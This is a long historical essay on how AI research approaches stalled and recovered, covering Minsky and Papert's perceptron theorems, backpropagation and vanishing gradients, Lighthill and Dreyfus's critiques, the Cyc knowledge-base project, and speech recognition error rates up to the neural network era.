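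Parity, the question of whether the number of active inputs is odd, extends exclusive-or to many inputs. Minsky and Papert proved that a machine can compute it only if at least one association unit receives every input. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) sets out the argument. Rearranging the inputs does not change parity, so averaging the machine over all rearrangements gives a machine that still works. Its weighted sum depends only on the number of active inputs, t, and is a polynomial in t whose degree is at most the largest number of inputs any association unit receives. As t rises from 0 to n, the total number of inputs, the correct answer flips at every step. The polynomial must therefore cross the machine's threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n.

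They also considered whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and a small change at either end would join them, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. If each association unit takes input from only a small circle, no unit covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total regardless of the other. Let S be the total for the original figure, and let l and r be the amounts added by the left and right changes. To classify all four figures correctly, the machine must satisfy S < 0, S + l > 0, S + r > 0 and S + l + r < 0. These are the exclusive-or conditions with different letters, so they can't all be met either.

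Even when units can take input from the whole picture, the weights can become extremely large. Suppose a machine for parity gives a total of at least 1 for pictures with an odd number of active points and at most 0 for the rest. Minsky and Papert showed that with n inputs its largest weight must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 10¹²⁰ for the 400 sensors of the Mark I. They proved that weights grow even faster for some other tasks, and remarked that a machine that needs more memory for its weights than for a list of all the pictures is hardly making an abstraction. This problem appears only as the task grows, so exclusive-or with two inputs doesn't show it.

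These theorems are correct, but their importance depends on the goal. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, pointed out in a 1970 review that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Since Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, failure at parity was a minor objection to his machine. Minsky and Papert were comparing it with ordinary computer programs, and by that standard its failure at connectedness was serious, because a small program can test connectedness while remembering only two positions in the picture.

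### The judgement about more layers

A short passage near the end of *Perceptrons* deals with networks that have several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect the virtues of the simple perceptron, such as its learning theorem, to carry over to these networks, and wrote of their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They offered no proof, called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem.

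The judgement did fit the experience of people who had tried to train networks with more than one layer. At Stanford University, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his students had a reliable training rule for one layer and spent years looking for one that worked for two. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 the single-layer rule was working well in antennas that learned to suppress jamming, and the group moved to that work. A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same problem with its machine, Minos. As its funding ran out around 1966, the team switched to Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by hand-written symbolic programs.

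Widrow later said the theorems in *Perceptrons* were irrelevant because his group had been working with much more complicated networks. His objection to the theorems is fair, but his group had failed to train those networks.

The failure was still weak evidence that multilayer networks were sterile. Their units switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so a slight change to a weight in a lower layer usually had no effect on the output, and researchers couldn't use the error to tell which way to move the weight. Without a rule for training the lower layers, work on a design would have stalled whether or not it would have performed well once trained. The failures did suggest that a training rule would be hard to find.

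### Why support disappeared

Many later accounts blame the book for the collapse of neural network research. Minsky encouraged this view in a 1981 interview, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits that there was some hostility behind the work and that it was partly motivated by a belief that money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. But he also maintains that AI researchers took the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general, when it had shown much less. Neural networks were popular again by then, and Olazaran notes that Minsky and Papert had an interest in playing down their part.

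*Perceptrons* can explain only part of the decline in neural network research, because some of it came before the book was published. Widrow's group and the SRI team had left the field three or four years earlier, though many of the book's arguments were already circulating and Minsky had been a consultant at SRI. Rosenblatt carried on, but he already lacked the money for large machines. His main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff, then an official, recalled grants of around $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get more money well before the book appeared.

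US public funding for science also grew more slowly from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget then required military research to have a direct military use. After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a colleague at Cornell University called him a victim of that amendment. According to the Open University, almost every part of AI that relied on the US government lost much of its budget, not just neural networks, and in Britain the Lighthill report of 1973 had a similar effect.

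Olazaran argues that the broad reading of the proofs prevailed because symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. This explains well how a theorem about one design could discredit a whole family of designs. However, he starts from the principle that technical superiority results from a scientific controversy and can't cause it, which leaves little room to find that technical failure mattered, but the interviews suggest that it did. Widrow and SRI's Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson all said that they couldn't train more than one layer and that other work had begun to look more promising.

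### Backpropagation and the reply of 1988

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the training method that made multilayer networks popular again. They replaced the abrupt switch with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. The method starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying at each step by the slope of the curve and by the weights to find how each weight affects the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Paul Werbos had described the idea in a 1974 thesis, when few people were working on neural networks.

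Backpropagation has no guarantee like Novikoff's. Training can end in a local minimum, a setting where every small change increases the error even though a better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged this but found it seldom mattered in their experiments. They concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism about multilayer machines was "misplaced".

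Minsky and Papert disagreed in a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. They described backpropagation as a form of hill-climbing, an old technique that improves a system by small steps. In their experience, hill-climbing worked on easy problems and became impractical on large ones. The examples from 1986 were small. One network needed 2,232 training trials to learn exclusive-or, and another needed 45,200 to learn parity for four inputs. Minsky and Papert said that nobody could tell whether 45,200 was good or bad without knowing why the procedure took so long. In his 1988 essay, Papert asked for a theory of tasks that would explain why learning took that many trials.

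This demand was reasonable, since their own theorems had shown how little can be inferred from the two-input case about larger ones. But they had no proof that backpropagation would deteriorate with size, and some early evidence suggested that it would not. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network with 203 inputs, to pronounce English text. After 50,000 training cycles on 1,024 words, it was 95 per cent accurate on those words and 78 per cent accurate on new text. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but NETtalk had needed about as much training as a network learning four-input parity, with about fifty times as many inputs. The difficulty evidently depended heavily on the kind of task as well as its size.

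Faster computers also changed what counted as a failure. Minsky told Olazaran that efficient learning in the 1960s had meant a few thousand trials, but by the late 1980s a million was "not so bad". If someone had tried backpropagation on parity in 1965 and needed 45,200 trials, the experiment might well have looked like a failure.

Mathematicians soon removed the concern about what multilayer networks could represent. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, given enough units. But the number of units may be enormous, and the theorem gives no method for finding the weights. Later results by Matus Telgarsky, and by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, showed that shallower networks would need exponentially many units to compute some functions that compact deeper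 networks can compute. Depth was therefore useful, but deep networks were the hardest to train in the 1990s.

### Vanishing gradients

The trouble came from the multiplication in backpropagation. The slope of a sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is the unit's output between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 0.25. Through ten layers, the slopes alone multiply the training signal by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The last layers then learn at a normal rate while the first barely change. Larger steps do not fix this, because steps big enough for the first layer would make training unstable in the last ones.

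Large weights could make up for the small slopes, but only within narrow bounds. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but the slope is that steep only when the unit's total input is zero, and large weights tend to push the total away from zero. At a total input of 5, the slope is below 0.007. Weights that are too large can also make the signal explode.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar state the general result in terms of κ, the steepest slope of the units' activation function, and ρ, the greatest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a signal. When ρκ is below 1, the backward signal shrinks at least as fast as (ρκ)ᴸ⁻¹ over L layers.

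The result came from work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their own output back in. When trained on a sequence of 100 steps, such a network behaves like one with 100 layers. In a 1991 thesis, Sepp Hochreiter traced the failure to learn from distant events to the repeated multiplication of the training signal. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi found in 1994 that a recurrent network of the usual kind can hold information reliably despite noise only if it operates in a range where the training signal from earlier steps fades exponentially, which makes that memory hard to learn. The problem was therefore not just a poor choice of weights.

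According to these analyses, even a capable deep network would fail to learn under the usual settings, so its failure was poor evidence of a limit. Researchers could also check the analyses separately, as Mayo recommends for auxiliary assumptions, because they could measure the training signal in each layer without taking a view on the future of neural networks. However, the analyses do not explain the whole stall. Networks with one or two hidden layers suffered much less from vanishing gradients, and small data sets and slow computers also held them back.

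### What the hardness theorem leaves open

In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that exact training is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, which seemed to point to a more fundamental obstacle. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could fail on a few contrived sets of examples and still succeed on photographs or handwriting. It also concerns a perfect fit, though most users accept a small number of errors, and it holds the network at three units, though an engineer can add more until training becomes easier. Finally, it covers units that switch abruptly, so it does not directly describe training with units whose output changes smoothly.

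The theorem on training three-unit networks rules out a guarantee that people might have hoped for. Novikoff proved that the perceptron rule always finds separating weights for a single unit if they exist, but no fast method can guarantee the same for three units unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem didn't contradict the results of Rumelhart and colleagues, who had never claimed such a guarantee. In the 1990s, support-vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin, offered more certainty because their training problem has no inferior local minima, and many researchers preferred them.

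### The repairs and the ImageNet result

Several changes kept the training signal at a usable size. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed setting the initial random weights so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The weights have to be set fairly exactly in a deep network, because a factor of 0.9 per layer shrinks a signal about 38,000-fold over 100 layers, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000-fold.

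Researchers also replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, which passes on positive totals unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Its slope is 1 when the total is positive, so the slopes along a path of active units no longer shrink the signal, though an inactive unit still blocks it. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the initial weights to these units by doubling their variance, because the units typically remove half of the signals.

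Data and hardware improved at the same time. ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled photographs, and graphics processors, chips designed for video games, could train networks much faster than ordinary processors. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight layers of adjustable weights, later known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. Entrants had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet had an error rate of about 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

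AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, used rectified units, and trained on two graphics processors for less than a week. Because all these things changed together, the contest result does not show how much each contributed. But the stall ended without a change of approach. AlexNet still used the central idea from 1986, training layers of units by backpropagation, and its layers were arranged like those of the networks that Yann LeCun and colleagues used to read handwritten postcodes in 1989.

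He and colleagues introduced the last major fix, residual connections, in late 2015, so it cannot explain the 2012 result. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer alone would multiply the training signal by 0.1, the connection raises the factor to 1.1. The signal can still shrink, since a factor of −0.5 becomes 0.5, but residual connections made networks of more than 100 layers practical.

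### Formal barriers and the AI winters

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar formalize their account of the AI winters, the two slumps in funding and confidence. They define a winter regime as one in which at least two of three constraints apply under realistic budgets for data and computation. The constraints match their three kinds of limit, on representation, training and learning from data, except that the one on learning from data applies as soon as theory can no longer guarantee good results from the available examples. They consider a winter regime necessary for an AI winter but not sufficient.

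The main proposition is weaker than this suggests. It states that if two of the constraints apply, the approach must have at least one of three failures: irreducible errors, infeasible training or uninformative guarantees. Each failure is little more than a restatement of one constraint, so a single constraint would be enough. The paper acknowledges that the proposition reorganises known results. But the claim that fragility is necessary for a winter would need evidence from many approaches, including fragile ones that prospered, whereas the paper examines two winters, chosen because they happened.

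Deep networks since 2012 are an awkward case for the paper's argument. The paper accepts that training remains intractable in the worst case and that the classical guarantees still do not explain why large networks work. By its own estimate, a network with 10,000 weights would need about 32 million examples for a useful guarantee. By the same rule, AlexNet would have needed roughly 190 billion images, but it had 1.2 million. On a literal reading, two of the three constraints applied to AlexNet when it won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The paper places modern systems outside the winter regime because training succeeds in practice and tends to find solutions that work on new data. That is true, but it makes practical success the test of whether a constraint counts, and nobody could have determined that from the theorems in advance.

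The theorem on single-layer machines also matches the first winter only loosely. The paper pairs the two, but the groups that gave up in the mid-1960s were trying to train networks with more layers, to which the theorem does not apply. Vanishing gradients support the paper's argument much better. The mathematics describes networks that people were trying to train, predicts how quickly the signal fades with depth, and shows what to change. When researchers made those changes, much deeper networks began to learn.

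## Cyc and hand-coded knowledge

Neural networks recovered once researchers had worked out how to train them, but their main rival, symbolic AI, fared differently. Symbolic AI relies on facts and rules that people write down, and its most ambitious project, Cyc, began in 1984 with the aim of encoding common sense by hand. Its founder, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, expected it to start learning by reading in about 1995. By the time he died in 2023, the project had taken some 2,000 person-years of work, and Cyc still could not learn by reading without people checking every entry. More than ten years before the project began, two critics had given reasons to expect trouble.

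### Lighthill's explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, a failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows much faster than the store itself.

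Suppose a program looks for a proof by applying one rule after another and has to try every sequence. With three applicable rules at each step, it has three sequences to try after one step, nine after two and 27 after three. More rules make the growth much steeper:

| Steps in the proof | 3 rules apply at each step | 6 rules apply | 30 rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 900 |
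| 3 | 27 | 216 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 24.3 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 60.5 million | 590 trillion |

Extra knowledge should make a program more capable, but if ten times as many rules apply at each step, a ten-step search takes ten billion times as long. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast would let a program with 30 applicable rules at each step search only about two steps further in the same time.

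Lighthill found that the successful programs relied on a great deal of stored human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He considered this a setback for the more ambitious hopes for AI, because the programs depended on what people had already worked out.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He pointed out that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

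A chess program can play well without searching the whole tree of possible games, so the tree's size alone is weak evidence about how well programs can play. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar correctly calculate that there are about 10¹²³ possible games, assuming about 35 legal moves in each position and 80 moves in a game. Even in the best case, the standard way of skipping irrelevant branches leaves more than 10⁶¹. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that programs would rise above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, after searching only a minute part of the tree.

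Lighthill also wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". Sixteen years later a neural network was reading handwritten postcodes. Lighthill had good evidence that the methods of 1972 were failing at this task, but he drew a conclusion about the task itself.

### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked how researchers measured their progress in his 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. When a program did well on a simple version of a task, its makers treated this as the first step toward the full task. Dreyfus objected that this assumes the rest of the work is more of the same, as if someone could reach the moon by climbing a tree because the climb brings them closer to it.

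Dreyfus thought AI was in this position because everyday life differs from a puzzle or a game, where somebody has already decided which facts matter. In everyday life people have to notice what is relevant, and he thought they did so through bodily skills and a familiarity with situations that no list of facts and rules could capture.

Dreyfus's record on chess was poor. In 1965 he emphasized the weakness of chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat him. He protested that he had only described the programs of the day, not said that a computer could never play well. But he had also argued that counting out possibilities could not replace the way good players zero in on promising moves, and Deep Blue won largely by counting out possibilities.

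The chess results show that Dreyfus could not reliably tell which tasks needed human judgement. They weaken his general point less, since Deep Blue's skill did not carry over to other tasks. However, that point applies equally well to early work that did lead to later advances. Rosenblatt's perceptron, for example, was a small success on simple images, and it was a first step toward AlexNet.

### How Cyc works

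Lenat turned to Cyc after two of his earlier programs stalled. AM (1976) started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, then stopped producing worthwhile concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also devise new rules, and with Lenat's help it won a tournament in designing fleets for a war game, but it eventually stalled too. Lenat concluded that such programs lacked the broad knowledge that people use to draw analogies when they are stuck.

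He soon applied this diagnosis to the whole field. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that decades of work on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had convinced them that all three had difficulty "scaling up" because they lacked a substantial base of real-world knowledge. They based the Cyc project on this inference from other researchers' slow progress.

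The project's staff write each piece of knowledge as an assertion in CycL, a logical language. They concentrate on what writers leave out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Every reader takes "its" to mean the horse's, but would take it to mean the barn's if "head" were replaced with "roof". So the staff record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that is still usually true, such as that animals have heads.

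Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with a case in which a person sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. Six rules supply the answer:

| Rule | What follows in this case |
|---|---|
| A daughter is a child of her parent | The girl is the person's child |
| People love their children | The person loves her |
| Someone who sees an event knows who did what | The person knows that she walked |
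| A first step is a significant achievement | She has achieved something significant |
| An achievement by a loved one makes people happy | The person is happy |
| Happy people smile | The person is smiling |

In logical notation, the second rule is

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y)).

The program adds the assumption that the person is not smiling and combines it with the rules until a contradiction appears. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation of the answer.

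Nearly all these rules have exceptions, so the result is an argument rather than a proof. If each of the six rules held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 74 per cent of the time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and a hundred rules that were each 99 per cent reliable would all hold only about 37 per cent of the time. When Cyc finds arguments on both sides of a question, it uses further rules to decide between them, for instance by preferring the more specific argument.

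Each assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, which can be a period, a place, a subject or a person's beliefs. Cyc can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real-world context. Contexts keep incompatible assertions apart and speed up reasoning, because the assertions in a context do not have to repeat the assumptions they share.

Cyc had trouble reasoning quickly, as one would expect from Lighthill's argument. CycL can express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes, and no known general method reasons quickly in such an expressive language. So Cyc's developers added specialised inference engines. One stores chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through every place in between. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 engines by 1989 and more than 1,100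 by 2023. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

The combinatorial explosion was real and made the general method unworkable. Cyc's developers got around it as Lighthill had described, by adding human knowledge about particular kinds of problem. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, they asked human experts how they did the task so quickly, and often built another reasoning engine based on the answer.

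### The moving date

In 1985, Lenat's team first planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and about 30,000 by 1993. Most articles were a paragraph long and took about a day to encode, so the team expected to need 150 person-years. They soon realised that encyclopedias leave out what everybody knows, which was the knowledge they wanted. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the whole task would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

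Lenat compared this work to priming a pump. Once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would understand text well enough to take in more with less and less help, and eventually it would carry out experiments of its own. Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, a midterm report, argued that the project might conclude within five years. Later forecasts put the point further off:

| Forecast made in | Assertions at the time | What Lenat expected |
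|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | About 1 million | Reading becomes easier than hand entry in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts |
| 1995 | About 1 million, after a rewrite | Cyc begins to learn by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public; by 2011 Cyc has learned everything humanity knows |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump is 95 per cent primed |

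Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted 100 person-years of effort since 1984. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which gives the later totals as about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The project took nearly six times the effort Lenat estimated in 1986 and produced more than a hundred times as many assertions as the 250,000 rules he had planned, though many assertions are simpler than rules.

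Missed dates alone prove little, since successful engineering projects miss them too. The stronger evidence is that the estimated time remaining did not shrink. It was about five years in 1990, up to ten in 1995 and ten in 2001 for the full ambition. The estimate of how much knowledge was needed also rose. By 2015 the knowledge base had passed 10 million facts, the point at which reading was supposed to take over from hand-coding, but this had not happened. By then Lenat associated a typical person's knowledge with 100 million facts.

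In Lakatos's terms, this looks like a degenerating programme, a label Dreyfus had applied to symbolic AI as a whole in the 1992 edition of his book. The label fits Cyc's main prediction better than its engineering. The contexts and specialised engines were changes to the protective belt, and they made inference faster, as the team had hoped. The changes meant to bring about learning did not work. In 2001 Lenat expected the public to enter 10 million assertions within about a year, but a free version, OpenCyc, attracted few users, and an online game in which players judged whether statements were true never got past its test version.

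### Does the stall show a limit?

In the model of unknown difficulty described earlier, 2,000 researcher-years without success would lower the probability that an approach can reach its goal from 50 to about 30 per cent. But that example allowed for difficulties of up to 100,000 researcher-years, and Lenat's estimate of 350 suggests a narrower range. If the difficulty lay between 35 and 3,500 researcher-years, a tenth of his estimate and ten times it, the same failure would lower the probability to about 11 per cent. A defender can answer that Lenat was a bad forecaster and that the range should have been wider. That is possible, but the confident forecasts were also part of the case for funding the project.

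The success of a rival method makes it more likely that Cyc stalled because of a limit in its approach. When no computer could converse or answer everyday questions, Cyc's stall might have meant only that the problem was hard for every approach. Language models trained on text then did both, without anyone writing their knowledge down in logic. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were better than Cyc at understanding and producing language.

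Cyc's secrecy makes its failure harder to judge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception as lukewarm outside Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had tested it privately without publishing the results. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that Cyc was better than its reputation. However, Cycorp had a strong commercial reason to publish any striking result, so the absence of one is some evidence against Cyc.

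Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the company's paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the software at the clinic was to find patients for clinical studies and give its reasons for choosing them. Lenat later said that the work there had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions used in answering queries were already in Cyc. The Stanford Magazine article also quotes Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team, who credits Cyc with ideas that later spread through computing, such as ways of representing context.

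If that figure is right, it is good evidence that hand-coded general knowledge can be reused, but it does not show progress toward learning by reading. The clinic's doctors typed queries in a restricted form of English and chose the intended meaning from a list, which avoided the step that was hardest for Cyc. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, also doubted how much the common-sense knowledge contributed to commercial projects, because programmers had often built each client's solution by hand. Their accounts cannot be checked. Cyc was evidently good enough for some specialised uses, but so were older and much smaller expert systems, which were programs built from specialists' rules.

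Lenat's remaining defence was that the knowledge base had never reached critical mass. Lenat and Marcus still described it as often "not deep and broad enough". That is hard to reconcile with Lenat's 2016 announcement that Cyc was essentially done and that most of what remained to add was specialised. Cycorp tried larger teams, but total productivity generally fell because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. The number of assertions had been doubling about every six years, and at that rate would reach 100 million in the early 2030s. Even if a critical mass exists, hand entry was a very slow way to reach it.

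The cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This is one sign in favour of the pump theory, because the cost should fall if existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to add. But by then Cycorp had turned to commercial work, and rules that a client has already written down are easier to encode than common sense. Practice alone could also explain much of the drop over so many years.

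The clearest evidence of where the project got stuck is its difficulty translating English into CycL. In 1994 Lenat and Guha reported that Cyc could parse the grammar of about 75 per cent of the sentences in news stories from an issue of *USA Today*, and could work out the meaning of most of those if it had all the proper names. In 2006 a Cycorp system that gathered facts from text produced sentences that human reviewers judged correct about half the time. The two tests differ too much to show a decline, but neither the 1994 result nor the one 12 years later was good enough for Cyc to read unsupervised. Lenat held that understanding ordinary text requires common sense, so Cyc needed common-sense knowledge to read, but it was supposed to get that knowledge by reading. Hand entry was meant to break this circle but had not done so after four decades.

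By 2023 Lenat and Marcus hoped to use a language model to translate English into CycL. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it meant that the date had touched the object. They thought that repairing such output might still be easier for Cyc than starting from the English alone. The proposal was sensible, and it relied on the rival approach for an ability that Cyc had been expected to develop from its own knowledge.

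There is strong evidence of a limit to writing a machine's starting knowledge by hand so that it can then learn by reading. The evidence is much weaker against Lenat's broader belief that an intelligent machine needs a vast amount of knowledge about the world. In *Logic, Math and AI*, a remembrance of Lenat, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram agrees wholeheartedly with that belief and treats how to encode the knowledge as a separate question. Language models arguably support Lenat's belief, since they absorb an enormous amount of knowledge from text.

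### Logic without hand-coded common sense

Formal logic has also worked well in other areas. In 2026, AI systems write mathematical proofs in languages such as Lean, and a small program checks every step against fixed logical rules. Mathematics suits this method because its rules have no exceptions. A valid proof is certain however long it is, whereas Cyc's everyday arguments tend to weaken as they grow longer.

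The combinatorial explosion is also less of an obstacle here, because a trained neural network proposes the steps and the logical program only has to check them. In the example with 30 applicable rules, an exhaustive search for a ten-step proof would cover up to 590 trillion sequences, but checking a finished proof takes ten steps. Volunteers also contributed to this success by hand-coding much of Lean's main library of definitions and theorems in the open, where anyone could use and test it.

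## Speech recognition before and after neural networks

Language models overtook Cyc without using any of its components. Progress in speech recognition also slowed for years under the dominant method, but in 2011 researchers replaced one component with a neural network and kept the rest of the system. This made error rates fall quickly again, and by 2017 the best systems made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on a well-known set of telephone calls.

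### The standard recogniser

By the end of the 1980s most speech researchers had settled on the hidden Markov model. It treats a word as a chain of short sounds and splits each sound into a beginning, a middle and an end, so "cat" becomes a chain of nine states. A speaker passes through the states in order and stays in each for a while. The states are hidden because the recogniser has only the audio and must work out which state produced each moment of it.

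The recogniser cuts the audio into frames, usually one every hundredth of a second, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe its mix of frequencies. For every state it has a formula that scores how typical a frame is of that state. In the 1990s and 2000s this formula was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. Several curves can cover different voices and accents better than one. For frames x₁ to xₙ and states s₁ to sₙ, the score is

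a(s₁, s₂) × … × a(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) × f(x₁ | s₁) × … × f(xₙ | sₙ),

where a is the probability of moving from one state to the next (or of staying put) and f is the mixture's score for a frame. A separate language model, at that time mostly built from counts of short word sequences, scores how plausible the words are. The recogniser chooses the sentence with the best combined score.

Multiplying the f terms assumes that each frame is independent of its neighbours, given the states. Everyone had always known this to be false, as Wegmann and Gillick (2010) noted in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, but nobody knew how much harm the assumption did.

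### The Switchboard record

Researchers measure accuracy by word error rate. They compare the output with a correct transcript of N words, count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and compute

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / N.

Suppose someone says "please send the report to me by Friday" and the recogniser writes "please send a report me by the Friday". It has substituted "a" for "the", dropped "to" and inserted a "the". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5 per cent. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 per cent.

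The best-known test uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics. In the March 2000 round, NIST (2000), the US standards agency, tested systems on Switchboard and on CallHome, a set of harder calls between friends and relatives. Cambridge University's system had a total error rate of 25.4 per cent, made up of 15.2 per cent substitutions, 7.7 per cent deletions and 2.5 per cent insertions. Its error rate on the Switchboard calls alone was 19.3 per cent. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collects most of the earlier results below.

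| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Best system in the first full test | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| Before 2015 | Deep networks at several laboratories | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | about 5.1% |
| By 2022 | Best published result | 4.3% |

The error rate fell by about 15 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000, and by about 6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004. Some of this slowdown may be due to the test, because the 2004 round used different calls. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same network had an error rate of 7.7 per cent on the Switchboard calls from 2000 and 10.8 per cent on the calls from 2004.

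The evidence for a plateau after 2004 is weaker than accounts from the time suggest. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists no test on telephone calls after the autumn of 2004, when the series turned to recorded meetings. Wegmann and Gillick wrote in 2010 that the machine error rate on conversation was still around 15 per cent, but their source was a 2006 article about IBM's work in the government programme behind the 2004 test. Still, they worked in the industry, so their report that gains from more data and better training "may well have run their course" is some evidence of a plateau.

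### Two diagnoses in 2010

In the spring of 2010, the writer Robert Fortner concluded that the approach to speech recognition of the previous two decades "has hit a dead end", as quoted in *Rest in Peas*, a post on a speech software forum (kmaclean, 2010). Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes his claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" and that funding then stopped. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeated the claim that extra data and computing power had made no difference.

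If the money did stop, part of the slowdown was due to reduced effort, which is weak evidence about the method's limits. Jeff Foley, of the speech company Nuance, also replied that Fortner had mixed up different tasks. Dictation software for one speaker with a close microphone was much more accurate than the figures for conversation implied, and its makers did not claim that it could transcribe conversations.

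Wegmann and Gillick ran experiments to find the fault. A deliberately simple recogniser had an error rate of 18 per cent on recordings of people reading newspaper sentences. They then replaced every frame in the test recordings with one drawn at random from the other frames assigned to the same state. The new recordings still consisted of real speech frames, but neighbouring frames no longer depended on each other. The error rate fell to about 0.5 per cent. With artificial frames generated from the recogniser's own bell curves, it was 0.2 per cent. The poor fit of the curves therefore seemed to cause very few of the errors, and they concluded that the false independence assumption was the significant source.

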